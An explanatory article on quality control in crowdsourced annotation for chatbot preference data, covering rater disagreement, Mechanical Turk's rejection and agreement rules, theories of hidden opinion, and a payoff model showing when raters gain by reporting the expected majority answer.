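# Paying Raters to Agree: Quality Control in Crowdsourced Annotation and the Pressure to Conform

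## Why raters are checked against one another, and what honest dissent looks like

Crowdsourced annotation is the practice of splitting a large labelling job into small tasks and paying many people, called raters, to do them, usually over the internet. AI developers depend on it for human judgments that a model can learn from. The requester is the company or researcher who commissions the ratings and decides whether to accept them. Some raters label single items, for example by marking whether a post is hateful. Others read two chatbot replies and pick the better one.

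Requesters have no answer key for most of these tasks, because the answers are what they are paying for. They therefore often compare raters with one another, and a rater who keeps differing from the rest may lose pay, reputation or access to further work. This catches some raters who do not read what they rate, but it can also penalize careful raters who disagree, and it gives every rater a reason to report the answer they expect from the others.

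Companies still use human ratings to improve the leading chatbots. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real users' ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review.

### From a choice between two replies to a reward model

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." The chatbot could express hope that the user's faith will bring strength, or it could leave religion out and remind the user that healing takes time. A rater sees the prompt with both replies and picks one, sometimes adding whether it is much better or only slightly better. On some projects, the rater may call a tie. Thousands of such choices make up a preference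 dataset.

Training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A developer takes a language model and changes its last stage so that it outputs a single numerical score for any reply. The developer then trains it on pairs of replies in which a rater chose one over the other, until the chosen replies tend to score higher. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to write replies that earn high scores. If most raters preferred the secular condolence, the chatbot will probably offer one to the next grieving user.

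This procedure relies on an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons that each reply has one underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. If a rater picks the faith-based reply after most others have picked the secular one, that choice is treated as a noisy reading of a ranking that everybody supposedly shares. The assumption doesn't allow for the two groups of raters wanting different things when they grieve.

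### Careless work, and work handed to a chatbot

Some ratings really are noise. Raters paid per task earn more by finishing sooner, and usually nobody watches them read. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes projects for OpenAI that can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom lost the work because they had let an AI do it. One contractor saw people use AI "all the time". Contractors who review their colleagues' work look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspicious speed. An internal document forbids them to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, or to tell a suspected colleague what raised the suspicion.

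Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for "various AI companies", though the article does not say that this person worked on OpenAI's projects. The contractor either ignored the replies and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that it mattered much because hundreds of other people were rating too. A few anonymous accounts cannot show how common this is, but research projects give a rough sense of the scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, discarded 151 of 972 judgments, about 16 percent, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, though incomplete pairs are not necessarily caused by carelessness.

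Requesters have two basic ways of catching such work. They can slip in gold questions, whose answers they have fixed in advance, or give each rater an agreement score, which measures how often the rater's answers match other people's on the same items. An agreement score should expose someone who keeps choosing the worst reply. How well it exposes random clicking depends on how much careful raters agree. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive and kept only raters who had passed both attention checks. Those raters matched one another 56 percent of the time. A person tossing a coin would have matched them 50 percent of the time, and telling the two apart would take a great many items.

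An agreement score may favor raters who use AI instead of catching them. The same researchers gave a language model the argument pairs, then removed one rater at a time from the pool and compared both that rater and the model with the remaining raters. In 84.1 percent of these comparisons, the model agreed with the others at least as often as the removed rater did. The researchers chose and prompted their model with care, and a rater in a hurry might get poorer answers. Still, someone who pastes the task into a chatbot could easily get a better agreement score than someone who does the job honestly.

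### How often raters agree, and why they often do not

Agreement in the persuasion study is at the low end of recent figures, but the other figures are not high either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously published only merged labels. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 people re-judge 1,000 pairs from an older dataset. Smaller sets of ratings come from *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which compares AI judges with human ones, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which covers conversations in dementia care. The coefficients in the table, alpha and kappa, correct for agreement by chance, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

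| What raters compared | Raters per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of two arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | several | alpha 0.12 |
| Helpfulness of two replies (de Langis and colleagues) | 3 | alpha 0.25 |
| Replies in MultiPref (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 4 | kappa 0.27 |
| Replies in HelpSteer2 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 3 to 5 | kappa 0.39 |
| Replies by six models (*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*) | 5 | alpha 0.47 |
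| Replies in dementia care (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | 3 | alpha 0.59 |

The rows use different coefficients and treat ties differently, so small gaps between them mean little. In the study of AI judges, 63 percent of the disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked a side. When both raters picked a side, they agreed well (kappa between 0.59 and 0.83). Some of the apparent conflict therefore comes from people drawing the line for "about the same" in different places. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues set aside the pairs on which raters had reported only ties or slight preferences, opposed choices remained on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

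To find out why, the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. One user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one reply was 356 words long while the other was 53. Another had told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one reply described such a server while the other began to act like one. In a smaller share of cases, a reply contained a mistake that some raters may have missed or thought unimportant. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, so a difference in length is only a possible reason for a particular rater's disagreement.

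de Langis and colleagues came closer to the raters themselves. They blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse, and recorded where the mouse went. Raters who disagreed with each other had uncovered as much of the text as raters who agreed (57 against 58 percent of the words), and had read it slightly more slowly. They had also moved back and forth between the two replies more often. That looks like hesitation over a close call and very little like haste, although raters who agreed were more likely to have gone back and reread something. The study admitted only people whose approval rate, the share of their past work that requesters had accepted, was at least 95 percent, so the most careless raters may never have got in.

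A single answer reveals little about the rater, as one case from that study shows. A user wanted flavourings for beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other said that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and a rater chose that one as the more helpful. Any agreement check would count this against the rater. But the mouse record shows that the rater lingered on the odd sentence about mayonnaise, so the choice may have been a joke or a slip, but it was not a failure to read.

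Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply again in 68 percent of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called a reply much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a fair amount of disagreement comes from close choices that the same rater could make either way, rather than from carelessness or principle.

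The remaining disagreement is honest dissent, where a careful rater differs from the majority because they judge differently. The condolence example is a clear case, and there is reason to think such cases are common. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to each country's population. Each person saw twenty everyday prompts and chose among four model-generated replies, two of which the researchers had selected to express opposed values, such as traditional and secular ones. The choices placed each person on two scales of values. Most people came out near the middle of both, but in every country a substantial share fell towards each of the four corners. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person's position rests on about fourteen choices at most, divided between the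 two scales. But some of it probably reflects real differences, since religious and secular respondents are likely to want different words of comfort.

### Tasks that ask for an opinion and tasks that ask for a rule

Whether dissent is welcome depends on what the requester needs the labels for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive tasks from prescriptive ones. In a descriptive task, raters give their own views, and the resulting dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In a prescriptive task, raters apply the requester's rule, whatever they think of it. A scholar who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that trains a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

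They showed the difference by randomly dividing sixty raters into three groups of twenty, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Raters in the first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and agreed 73.9 percent of the time on average (kappa 0.20). The second group received detailed guidelines and judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. Their agreement was 93.7 percent (kappa 0.78). The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition, and agreed no better than the first group, at 72.5 percent (kappa 0.15).

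When a task has a detailed rule, a rater who differs from the rest has probably misapplied it, or else the rule is unclear, and the requester should want to know which. The requester may want raters to match one another on such a task. Even then, matching the others is only an indirect check on whether a rater followed the rule, because the majority can misread a guideline that one person has understood. When the requester wants opinions, a low agreement coefficient shows at most that the question is subjective, not that anyone worked badly.

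The third group is a problem for preference datasets. An instruction to choose "the more helpful reply", even with a few examples, is about as vague as a one-line definition of hate speech, so raters will fill the gap with their own views. A single project can also mix the two purposes. According to the documents that Cox saw, OpenAI's contractors train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Those are company rules, and raters should follow them even if they enjoy flattery. But raters can't choose between the two condolences by applying a rule against flattery.

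### Two theories of hidden opinion

Social scientists have long studied people who say what they expect others to approve of. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) wanted to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, even the revolutionaries. Each person in his model has a private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, the position they display. When choosing what to display, people weigh the rewards and punishments for a stance against the discomfort of betraying their own view. That discomfort grows with the distance between the two preferences. Kuran leaves out the hope of changing the outcome as a motive, because one person's effect on it is negligible. A hated government can then look secure for years and lose its support rapidly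 once people see others defect.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who directed a West German polling institute, studied why people stay silent rather than why they misstate their views. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), she argues that people fear isolation and constantly estimate which opinions are gaining ground, using what she calls a "quasi-statistical organ". Those who feel they are losing speak less, which makes their side seem weaker than it is and silences more of them. To test the idea, her interviewers asked people to imagine a long train journey on which the passengers begin to talk about a controversial subject. In August 1972, among West Germans who expected socialism to establish itself in their country, 53 percent of those who welcomed the prospect said they would join the conversation, compared with 28 percent of those who feared it, even though the second group was larger. On two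 of her topics, however, the losing minority was at least as willing to talk as the majority, and she concluded that a long struggle may leave a "hard core" that will not be silent.

Kuran would recognise the position of a rater whose pay depends on agreement. A rater who deviates from the majority loses pay, and avoiding that means guessing what the majority will answer. A single rater also has almost no influence on the finished chatbot, as the contractor who picked the worst replies had noticed. Kuran's model suggests that raters would give way first where their preferences are weak. Someone who only slightly prefers the faith-based condolence compromises very little by choosing the other, so a small payment might be enough.

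Other parts of the comparison fit badly. Raters are usually anonymous to one another and never see one another's answers. The pressure comes from the requester, who sees every answer next to an account and decides about the money, so fear of isolation plays little part. Because raters can't observe their peers, they have to guess the majority view from the instructions, past feedback and a general sense of what people like. This also removes the mechanism behind a spiral, since when one rater hides an opinion, the next sees nothing different and has no new reason to hide one too. Raters are not always so isolated, and Cox mentions Slack channels in which contractors ask each other for advice. But raters could conform on a large scale without any spiral, each making the same guess alone. Whether they do has to be tested in experiments on raters, because the history of revolutions cannot settle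 it.

### Three ways for a dissenting answer to disappear

Suppose seven out of ten potential raters prefer the secular condolence and three prefer the religious one, and the finished preference dataset contains only a verdict for the secular reply. The minority view could be missing for at least three reasons.

The three may have taken part and chosen the secular reply because they expected the others to choose it. This is the reporting effect, in which raters change what they report to match others. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, concludes that the threat of non-payment leads raters in poorer countries to suppress their own judgment and guess what the requester wants. That conclusion rests largely on accounts of working conditions. To measure the effect, a researcher has to give comparable raters the same items under different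 payment rules and see whether the answers change. The researcher also needs a control group, because answers to close choices change within three days even when the payment rule stays the same. If the effect is real, the remedy is to change how raters are paid.

The three may also be missing from the pool. Under the selection effect, requesters remove dissenting raters or keep them out, or the dissenters get tired of losing money and leave, so the remaining raters agree more. This can happen even in a very small group. One study comparing AI judges with human ones started with six raters, found that one agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), and left that person out of the human reference. The omitted rater may have been careless or may have had unusual taste, and the two numbers can't distinguish between these explanations. The useful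 evidence in such cases is a record of who left or lost access, the answers they had given, and some independent sign of whether they had read the items. A new payment rule would not bring these people back, so the requester would have to change the rules for admitting and removing raters.

In the last case, all ten gave honest ratings, and the requester merged their answers into one label. Munir and colleagues describe majority voting as a main point at which minority views drop out of datasets. This aggregation effect is the easiest of the three to detect if someone has kept the individual ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could count the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 only because the datasets' creators still had those ratings. The effect is also the easiest to undo, since a developer can train on the separate answers instead. But separate answers don't help if three of the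 ten had already written down what they thought the other seven would say.

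## Rejection, approval rates and reputation scores

When a requester rejects an answer, the rater loses the payment for it and usually some reputation, which can be worth far more. This is easiest to see on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because Amazon published the site's rules and researchers studied them for years. On the site, which opened in 2005, requesters posted small tasks and raters chose which ones to do. Krista Pawloski, who began working there in 2008, recounts in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon shut it down on 30 September 2026, after competitors such as Outlier, Telus and Prolific had taken over more and more of the work.

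### What one rejection cost

*Operating an employer reputation system* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) describes how raters' work was approved or rejected. After a rater submitted a task, the requester could approve or reject it. If the requester did neither, Amazon approved it automatically after 30 days at most. Approved work earned the advertised payment, usually less than 50 cents. Rejected work earned nothing, though the requester could still keep and use the answers. The rejection form had a field for a reason, but it accepted a single letter or a full stop. Raters could write to the requester to object, but Amazon refused to mediate. One requester told Silberman and Irani that reading such an email cost more than the task had paid.

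Each decision also changed the rater's approval rate, which requesters used to decide who could take their tasks. Behavioural scientists often asked for a rate of 95 percent and at least 100 completed tasks, according to CloudResearch, a company that sells access to vetted raters. They could also ask for a higher rate, such as 99 percent.

The higher the approval-rate threshold, the more approved tasks a rater needs to offset a rejection. A rater with 990 approved tasks and 10 rejected ones has an approval rate of exactly 99 percent. One more rejection lowers it to 98.9 percent, and the rater then needs 99 approved tasks in a row to get back to 99 percent. In general, if the threshold is *t*, each rejection takes *t*/(1 − *t*) approved tasks to offset, which is 19 tasks at a 95 percent threshold and 99 tasks at a 99 percent threshold.

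Rejections lower an experienced rater's approval rate less. A rater with 5,000 approved tasks and no rejections can take 50 rejections without falling below 99 percent, while one with 100 approved tasks can take only one. But requesters could also reject many tasks at once, because raters often did many copies of a task for the same requester. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) lists mass rejections among the problems that raters brought to Turkopticon, the website where they reviewed requesters. A rater at exactly 99 percent who had 50 tasks rejected would need 4,950 more approved tasks to get back to 99 percent.

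Forum posts by raters give a rough idea of how long it takes to offset a rejection. Many requesters admitted only raters who had completed a certain number of approved tasks, commonly 5,000. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) collected posts in which raters said how long this had taken them. The answers ranged from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, that is almost 200 hours, or about 140 seconds per task. Offsetting one rejection at the 99 percent threshold would then take nearly four hours, and offsetting the batch of fifty would take more than 190. The estimate relies on a handful of forum threads, and Kummerfeld's summary calls the 2.25 months full-time work, although the calculation assumes about half that. The work raters did to reach the required number of approvals also paid badly. The median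 wage on Mechanical Turk was $2.54 an hour, compared with $4.14 for tasks that required a number of earlier approvals.

Amazon also awarded a separate mark of reputation, the Masters qualification, using secret criteria. Tasks posted through the website were open only to Masters unless the requester found and changed the setting. Silberman and Irani report that experienced raters who didn't receive the qualification speculated endlessly about what earned it. Raters surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) called it biased and largely ineffective. Raters who don't know how a company calculates their reputation can't rule out that disagreeing with others lowers it.

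### A rule that could reject dissenters automatically

Requesters on Mechanical Turk could automate the decision to reject work. One of the tools Amazon supplied for this, SimplePlurality, compared raters with one another. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* describes how it worked (a "HIT", or human intelligence task, is Amazon's term for a single piece of work).

The requester gave the same task to several raters and listed the questions to compare. For each question, the software calculated the share of raters who gave the same answer. If that share was above the requester's chosen threshold, the answer became the agreed one. The software then gave each rater an agreement score, the percentage of questions on which the rater gave the agreed answer, excluding questions without one. The requester could have the software approve everyone who reached a certain score and reject everyone who fell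 below another, with a reason written in advance.

Amazon illustrated the scores with three raters who answered four questions about an item of clothing:

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue |
| C | large | large | large | large |
| D | furry | fur | furr | none |
| Agreement score | 100% | 66% | 66% | |

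Raters 2 and 3 each differed from the majority once. Amazon's example ends with the scores, but a requester who had set the rejection threshold at 70 would have rejected both raters' work and paid them nothing, even though each belonged to the majority that outvoted the other. One of them may have been careless, or the garment may have been hard to classify, such as a heavy blue-green cardigan. Question D shows another weakness, which is that the software compared the exact text. If two raters had typed "fur", the third would have lost a point for typing "furr".

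The rule would do even worse on matters of opinion. The attentive raters in the persuasion study agreed with one another only 56 percent of the time. At that rate, when three of them choose between two arguments, each has about a 22 percent chance of being outvoted. Over three questions, assuming the answers are independent, an attentive rater has a 53 percent chance of being outvoted at least once and falling below 70. Someone who clicks at random alongside two attentive raters has a 63 percent chance. The requester would reject about half of the attentive raters and still pay more than a third of the random clickers. Longer tasks would make the scores steadier but wouldn't separate the two groups much, because attentive raters would average about 78 percent and random clickers about 72 percent.

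Requesters could choose milder settings. *Review Policies*, a page of sample code for requesters, has an example that rejects raters only if they score below 34. With three questions, this spares a rater who dissents once and rejects one who dissents twice. None of the worked cases in Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* rejects anyone for disagreeing. In one, three raters check twenty photos for inappropriate content, and a rater's approval depends on five photos for which the requester already knows the answer. The software uses agreement only for the other fifteen. Amazon's documentation shows that requesters could automatically reject raters for disagreeing, but not how many did.

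Disagreement could also disappear without costing anyone money. According to Amazon's *Review Policies*, a requester could have the software keep adding raters until enough of them agreed. Another option left rejected work out of the agreement calculation, so a rejected dissenting answer would no longer count as evidence that the question was contested.

Requesters with some programming skill didn't need SimplePlurality. Silberman and Irani describe a workflow in which two people tag the same photo. If their tags match, the requester's software pays both. If not, it gives the photo to a third person, pays the two who agree and treats the other person's tags as wrong.

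SimplePlurality was still in Amazon's documentation in September 2025, but it ended with Mechanical Turk a year later. Other platforms have had similar rules. An example in the documentation of Toloka, another crowdsourcing platform, rejects all of a rater's responses if they differ significantly from the majority, once the rater has given at least ten. A single odd answer therefore matters less than in Amazon's example, but a rater who fails has every response rejected at once. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* presents majority vote as an option for requesters who can't keep adding new gold questions, and the company included it in two of its three ready-made sets of quality rules. These pages date from 2023 and 2024, so Toloka may have changed its rules since.

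Comparing raters with one another appeals to requesters because it costs nothing extra when several raters are already rating each item. Gold questions cost money, because someone has to write them and the requester pays raters to answer questions whose answers are already known.

### How raters avoid rejection

McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 1,092 comments that 391 American raters had written about Mechanical Turk's terms of use. Rejection came up in 437 of them, partly because the researchers had opened separate discussions about requesters' right to refuse payment and about who owned rejected work, which supplied 303 of the 437. The comments are more informative about how raters protected themselves.

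Most of the raters' complaints were not about opinions. They accepted that a requester should reject work by someone who had not read the instructions, but they objected to being penalized for the requester's mistakes. One was denied payment for a survey for supposedly skipping the translation part, but the survey had no translation part. Others received no usable explanation and wondered how they were supposed to do better next time.

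So raters avoided requesters they didn't know and preferred short, concrete tasks with clear standards to long or vague ones. Some also adjusted their work. One rater used a character counter and wrote 50 characters more than the required minimum, to be safe. Another said that much of the effort that raters put in "is research into avoiding unfair rejections". *Incorporating Worker Perspectives* found that raters were similarly cautious about money, preferring reliable, reasonable payments to very high but uncertain ones.

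This matters for preference datasets because a cautious rater would avoid a task as vague as picking the more helpful of two replies. Some people would then never enter the data, a selection effect that no requester intended and that would not be visible in a list of removed raters. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because the people who stay away might be those who have learned that their views are unusual, or those who most need the money and can least afford a rejection. McInnis and colleagues did not count how many raters used each strategy, and what people report in a comment may differ from what they do when a well-paid task appears.

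### What raters of AI systems report

Many people who rate chatbots work for contracting firms that pay by the hour. Of the 160 American data workers surveyed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), about four in five were employees of some kind and the rest were independent contractors. Hourly raters rarely lose pay over a single answer. They are more likely to lose a project or their account because of a low score.

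Half of the respondents found the standards for remaining in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36 percent found them very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. One former rater for Outlier lost access for three months for violating community guidelines and got what looked like an automatic reply from the support desk. A manager eventually restored the account, which led the rater to suspect that software had flagged it for no good reason.

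In the same study, a former Outlier worker complained that the projects were subjective, "but they like to say it is objective". The worker was an expert in business, but the reviewer who had marked the work down was not. Managers discouraged an appeal and advised doing more tasks to bring up the average. They were in effect treating one reviewer's judgment as the correct answer, which gives a rater in that position a reason to learn the reviewer's taste, whether or not anyone calculates an agreement score.

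Another worker, in Texas, rated AI replies for GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google. She or he had to reach 97 percent accuracy, though the guidelines did not cover many of the replies. The study does not explain how GlobalLogic measured accuracy. If the company compared raters with a reviewer or with one another, the target was very high. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, even raters given detailed rules for hate speech agreed only 93.7 percent of the time.

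Raters at GlobalLogic sometimes had to settle disagreements in person. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees for a September 2025 Guardian article, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One interviewee said that after she rated a pair of replies, other raters got the same pair, and they held a "consensus meeting" if their ratings differed. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

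Antonio Casilli, a sociologist whom Bansal also interviewed, acknowledged that working together can make ratings more accurate, but thought that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. Unlike a majority vote, a meeting gives a rater who has overlooked a mistake the chance to notice it. It also puts the rater in front of the person who disagrees, so the fear of isolation that Noelle-Neumann described applies much better here than on Mechanical Turk. If the contractor stores only the ratings from after the meeting, nobody who uses the data later can tell whether a rater was persuaded or just gave in.

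Google told the newspaper that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many aggregated data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, but that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, an answer changed under pressure would distort a measurement of Gemini, Google's chatbot, but would not go directly into its training. Google's published statement does not mention the meetings. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

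All of this is testimony from small or self-selected groups. A union of workers at Google's parent company, part of the Communications Workers of America, organized the survey with TechEquity, which campaigned with the union for better conditions. They found respondents through social media and worker networks, where people with grievances are probably easier to reach. The account of the consensus meetings comes from a single anonymous employee. The sources also overlap, since Pawloski, the rater who wrote about Mechanical Turk's end, is an organizer at Turkopticon, as Kauffman was, and appears in the union's study. The 31 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many raters companies suspend. The accounts do establish that some raters have worked under standards they could not determine, and that at least one saw colleagues give up their answers under pressure.

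### What a good reputation is worth to requesters

Without any sanction, someone could submit random answers all day and collect full pay. Silberman and Irani criticize Mechanical Turk at length, but they accept that the threat of rejection deterred this fairly well. They also quote the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis, who argued in 2010 that requesters who can't tell good raters from bad ones will pay everyone as if they were bad, and the good ones will leave. A reputation that requesters can trust would protect careful raters from being underpaid in this way.

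Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for CloudResearch, think that researchers reject too little work. In the company's data, almost 90 percent of researchers rejected less than 1 percent of the work they received. The three argue that a requester who pays for obvious junk passes the problem on to the next study, because the rater arrives there with a spotless record. CloudResearch has an interest in describing Mechanical Turk's reputation system as broken, since it sells an alternative, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

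Their list of good grounds for rejection includes giving the same answer all the way down a page, finishing impossibly fast, typing gibberish and failing several simple attention checks, but not disagreeing with other raters. A requester can look for every sign on the list without knowing what anyone else answered, and so can punish careless work severely without penalizing honest dissent.

The leniency of most requesters also limits what an approval rate can reveal. *A panel for lemons?* (2019), drawing on five studies with 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers, examines how a bias towards positive evaluations can make the reputation system less informative. If requesters rarely reject work, careless raters can also keep a 99 percent approval rate. A careful rater who works for one of the few requesters with a strict majority rule will end up with a lower rate than people who have never faced such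 a rule.

Approval rates nevertheless gave some indication of data quality. Edelman and colleagues cite experiments by Peer and colleagues (2014), who found that raters with approval rates above 95 percent rarely failed attention checks and gave better data than raters with lower rates. Adding attention checks improved the data only among raters with lower rates, and not always then. This gave researchers running psychology questionnaires a good reason to set an approval threshold and leave out attention checks.

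By 2021, a 95 percent approval rate no longer seemed to be enough. Kummerfeld divided raters into fifteen groups of about fifteen people, by approval rate and number of approved tasks, and gave them two jobs. In one, they marked every phrase in a short document that referred to either of two given entities. In every group with approval rates between 97 and 99 percent, fewer than a quarter of raters did this acceptably. Raters above 99 percent did better, especially those with more approved tasks. When Kummerfeld then admitted anyone above 99 percent with at least 1,000 approved tasks, 60 out of 92 met the standard. Raters did better overall at the other job, rating how positive or negative a text was, but those below 99 percent again did worse.

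Experienced raters may do better partly because they decline some tasks. In the first job, 657 people opened the task and returned it unfinished, without penalty, and more people did so in the groups that scored well. Some of them probably expected to do it badly or thought it paid too little for the time it took. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters can often ask for fewer than 5,000 approved tasks, but warned that the results might encourage requesters to demand higher approval rates, which would leave raters more exposed to unfair rejections.

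Neither set of experiments tested whether raters with high approval rates are more or less likely to dissent honestly. Kummerfeld scored the first job against an existing answer key and the second against earlier human ratings of the same texts, so a rater who heard sarcasm differently from the earlier raters would have counted as a poor one. Approval rates also don't record why requesters rejected the work. A person who clicked at random and a person who called a coat a sweater can end up with the same 98 percent. A requester may well accept that for tasks with a right answer. For a preference dataset, however, a threshold of 99 percent could filter out both carelessness and dissent, and nobody could tell from the finished data how much of each had been removed.

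### Automated decisions under European law

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. When an automated system takes or supports a decision to suspend an account or refuse payment, the platform must give the worker written reasons. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees, and they apply to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

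These rules would give a rater in Berlin a much fuller explanation than Mechanical Turk required when it accepted a single full stop as the reason for a rejection. They would not protect a rater doing the same task in Nairobi or Texas, and Kauffman points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for data workers. How the directive applies is also uncertain when the requester sets the rejection threshold and the platform only carries it out, as with SimplePlurality. A duty to give reasons also does not rule out disagreement as a reason, so a platform could truthfully tell a rater in writing that the other two had answered "coat".

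## When it pays a rater to report the expected majority answer

A rater who could lose money or reputation by disagreeing with other raters can either work carefully and hope the others reach the same answer, or guess what the others will say. The better strategy for the rater depends on the task.

Researchers call the simplest payment rule of this kind output agreement. Two raters answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives the example of two people who transcribe the same thirty-second audio clip. Each earns a fixed amount minus a deduction for every edit needed to turn one transcript into the other. When raters choose between reply A and reply B, their answers can only match or differ. The majority rules on Mechanical Turk worked similarly but compared each rater with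 several people at once.

### The condition for misreporting

Suppose that a match earns a rater the amount *g* and a mismatch costs the amount *l*. The rater has read both replies, prefers B, and thinks there is a probability *p* that a randomly chosen peer will report A. On average, reporting A is then worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, and reporting B is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*. The difference between them is

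(2*p* − 1)(*g* + *l*).

Reporting A therefore pays better whenever *p* is above one half. The rater's preference for B affects expected pay only by lowering *p*, since someone who likes B has some reason to think that others do too. A dissenter gains by misreporting if they still think a peer is more likely to give the other answer after counting their own view as evidence.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, and so will not report the bad experience if the reward is "simply for agreeing". In the paper's numerical example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85 percent of the people who try it, and a bad one pleases 45 percent. Someone who dislikes the product should be 79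 percent sure that it is bad. But there is a 54 percent chance that the next person will like it, so a rater paid for matching that person's rating should praise a product they believe is bad.

Honest reporting pays every rater only if raters with either opinion expect a peer to agree with them. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) explain in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that a rater with a high opinion must think a peer more likely to have a high opinion than a low one, and a rater with a low opinion must think the opposite. If raters already know that one answer is popular, this condition usually fails for those who prefer the other.

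### Two condolences and seven cents

In the earlier example of the grieving user, A is the secular condolence and B is the religious one. A rater thinks there is an 80 percent chance that 70 percent of raters prefer A, and a 20 percent chance that only 30 percent do. Before considering their own reaction, the rater should estimate a 62 percent chance that a random peer prefers A (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

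The rater then reads the replies and prefers B. That would be a more common reaction if B were the favorite, so the rater should become less sure that A is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is the favorite falls from 80 percent to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63.2 percent.

The chance that a random peer prefers A is now 0.632 × 0.7 + 0.368 × 0.3, or 55.3 percent. If the peers answer honestly, reporting A is still more likely to produce a match. Suppose a match earns $0.20 and a mismatch costs $0.50 in lost standing. Reporting A is then worth about 7 cents more per item than reporting B.

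A rater who would give up 10 cents to avoid reporting something they don't believe will still report B, even if reporting A is worth 7 cents more. But if that rater's approval rate is close to a threshold, a mismatch might cost $5 instead of 50 cents, and reporting A would then be worth 55 cents more. As in Kuran's model, raters who only slightly prefer B would switch to A first.

The result also depends on what the rater believes about the other raters. The table changes one assumption at a time for a rater who prefers B and expects them to answer honestly.

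| Change to the example | Chance that a peer reports A | Better report | Advantage per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | A | 7 cents |
| A mismatch costs $5 | 55.3% | A | 55 cents |
| The rater is certain that 70% prefer A | 70% | A | 28 cents |
| The rater has no idea which reply is the favorite | 42% | B | 11 cents |
| The rater is 80% sure that B is the favorite | 33.9% | B | 23 cents |
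| 90% of raters prefer the favorite, whichever it is | 34.6% | B | 22 cents |

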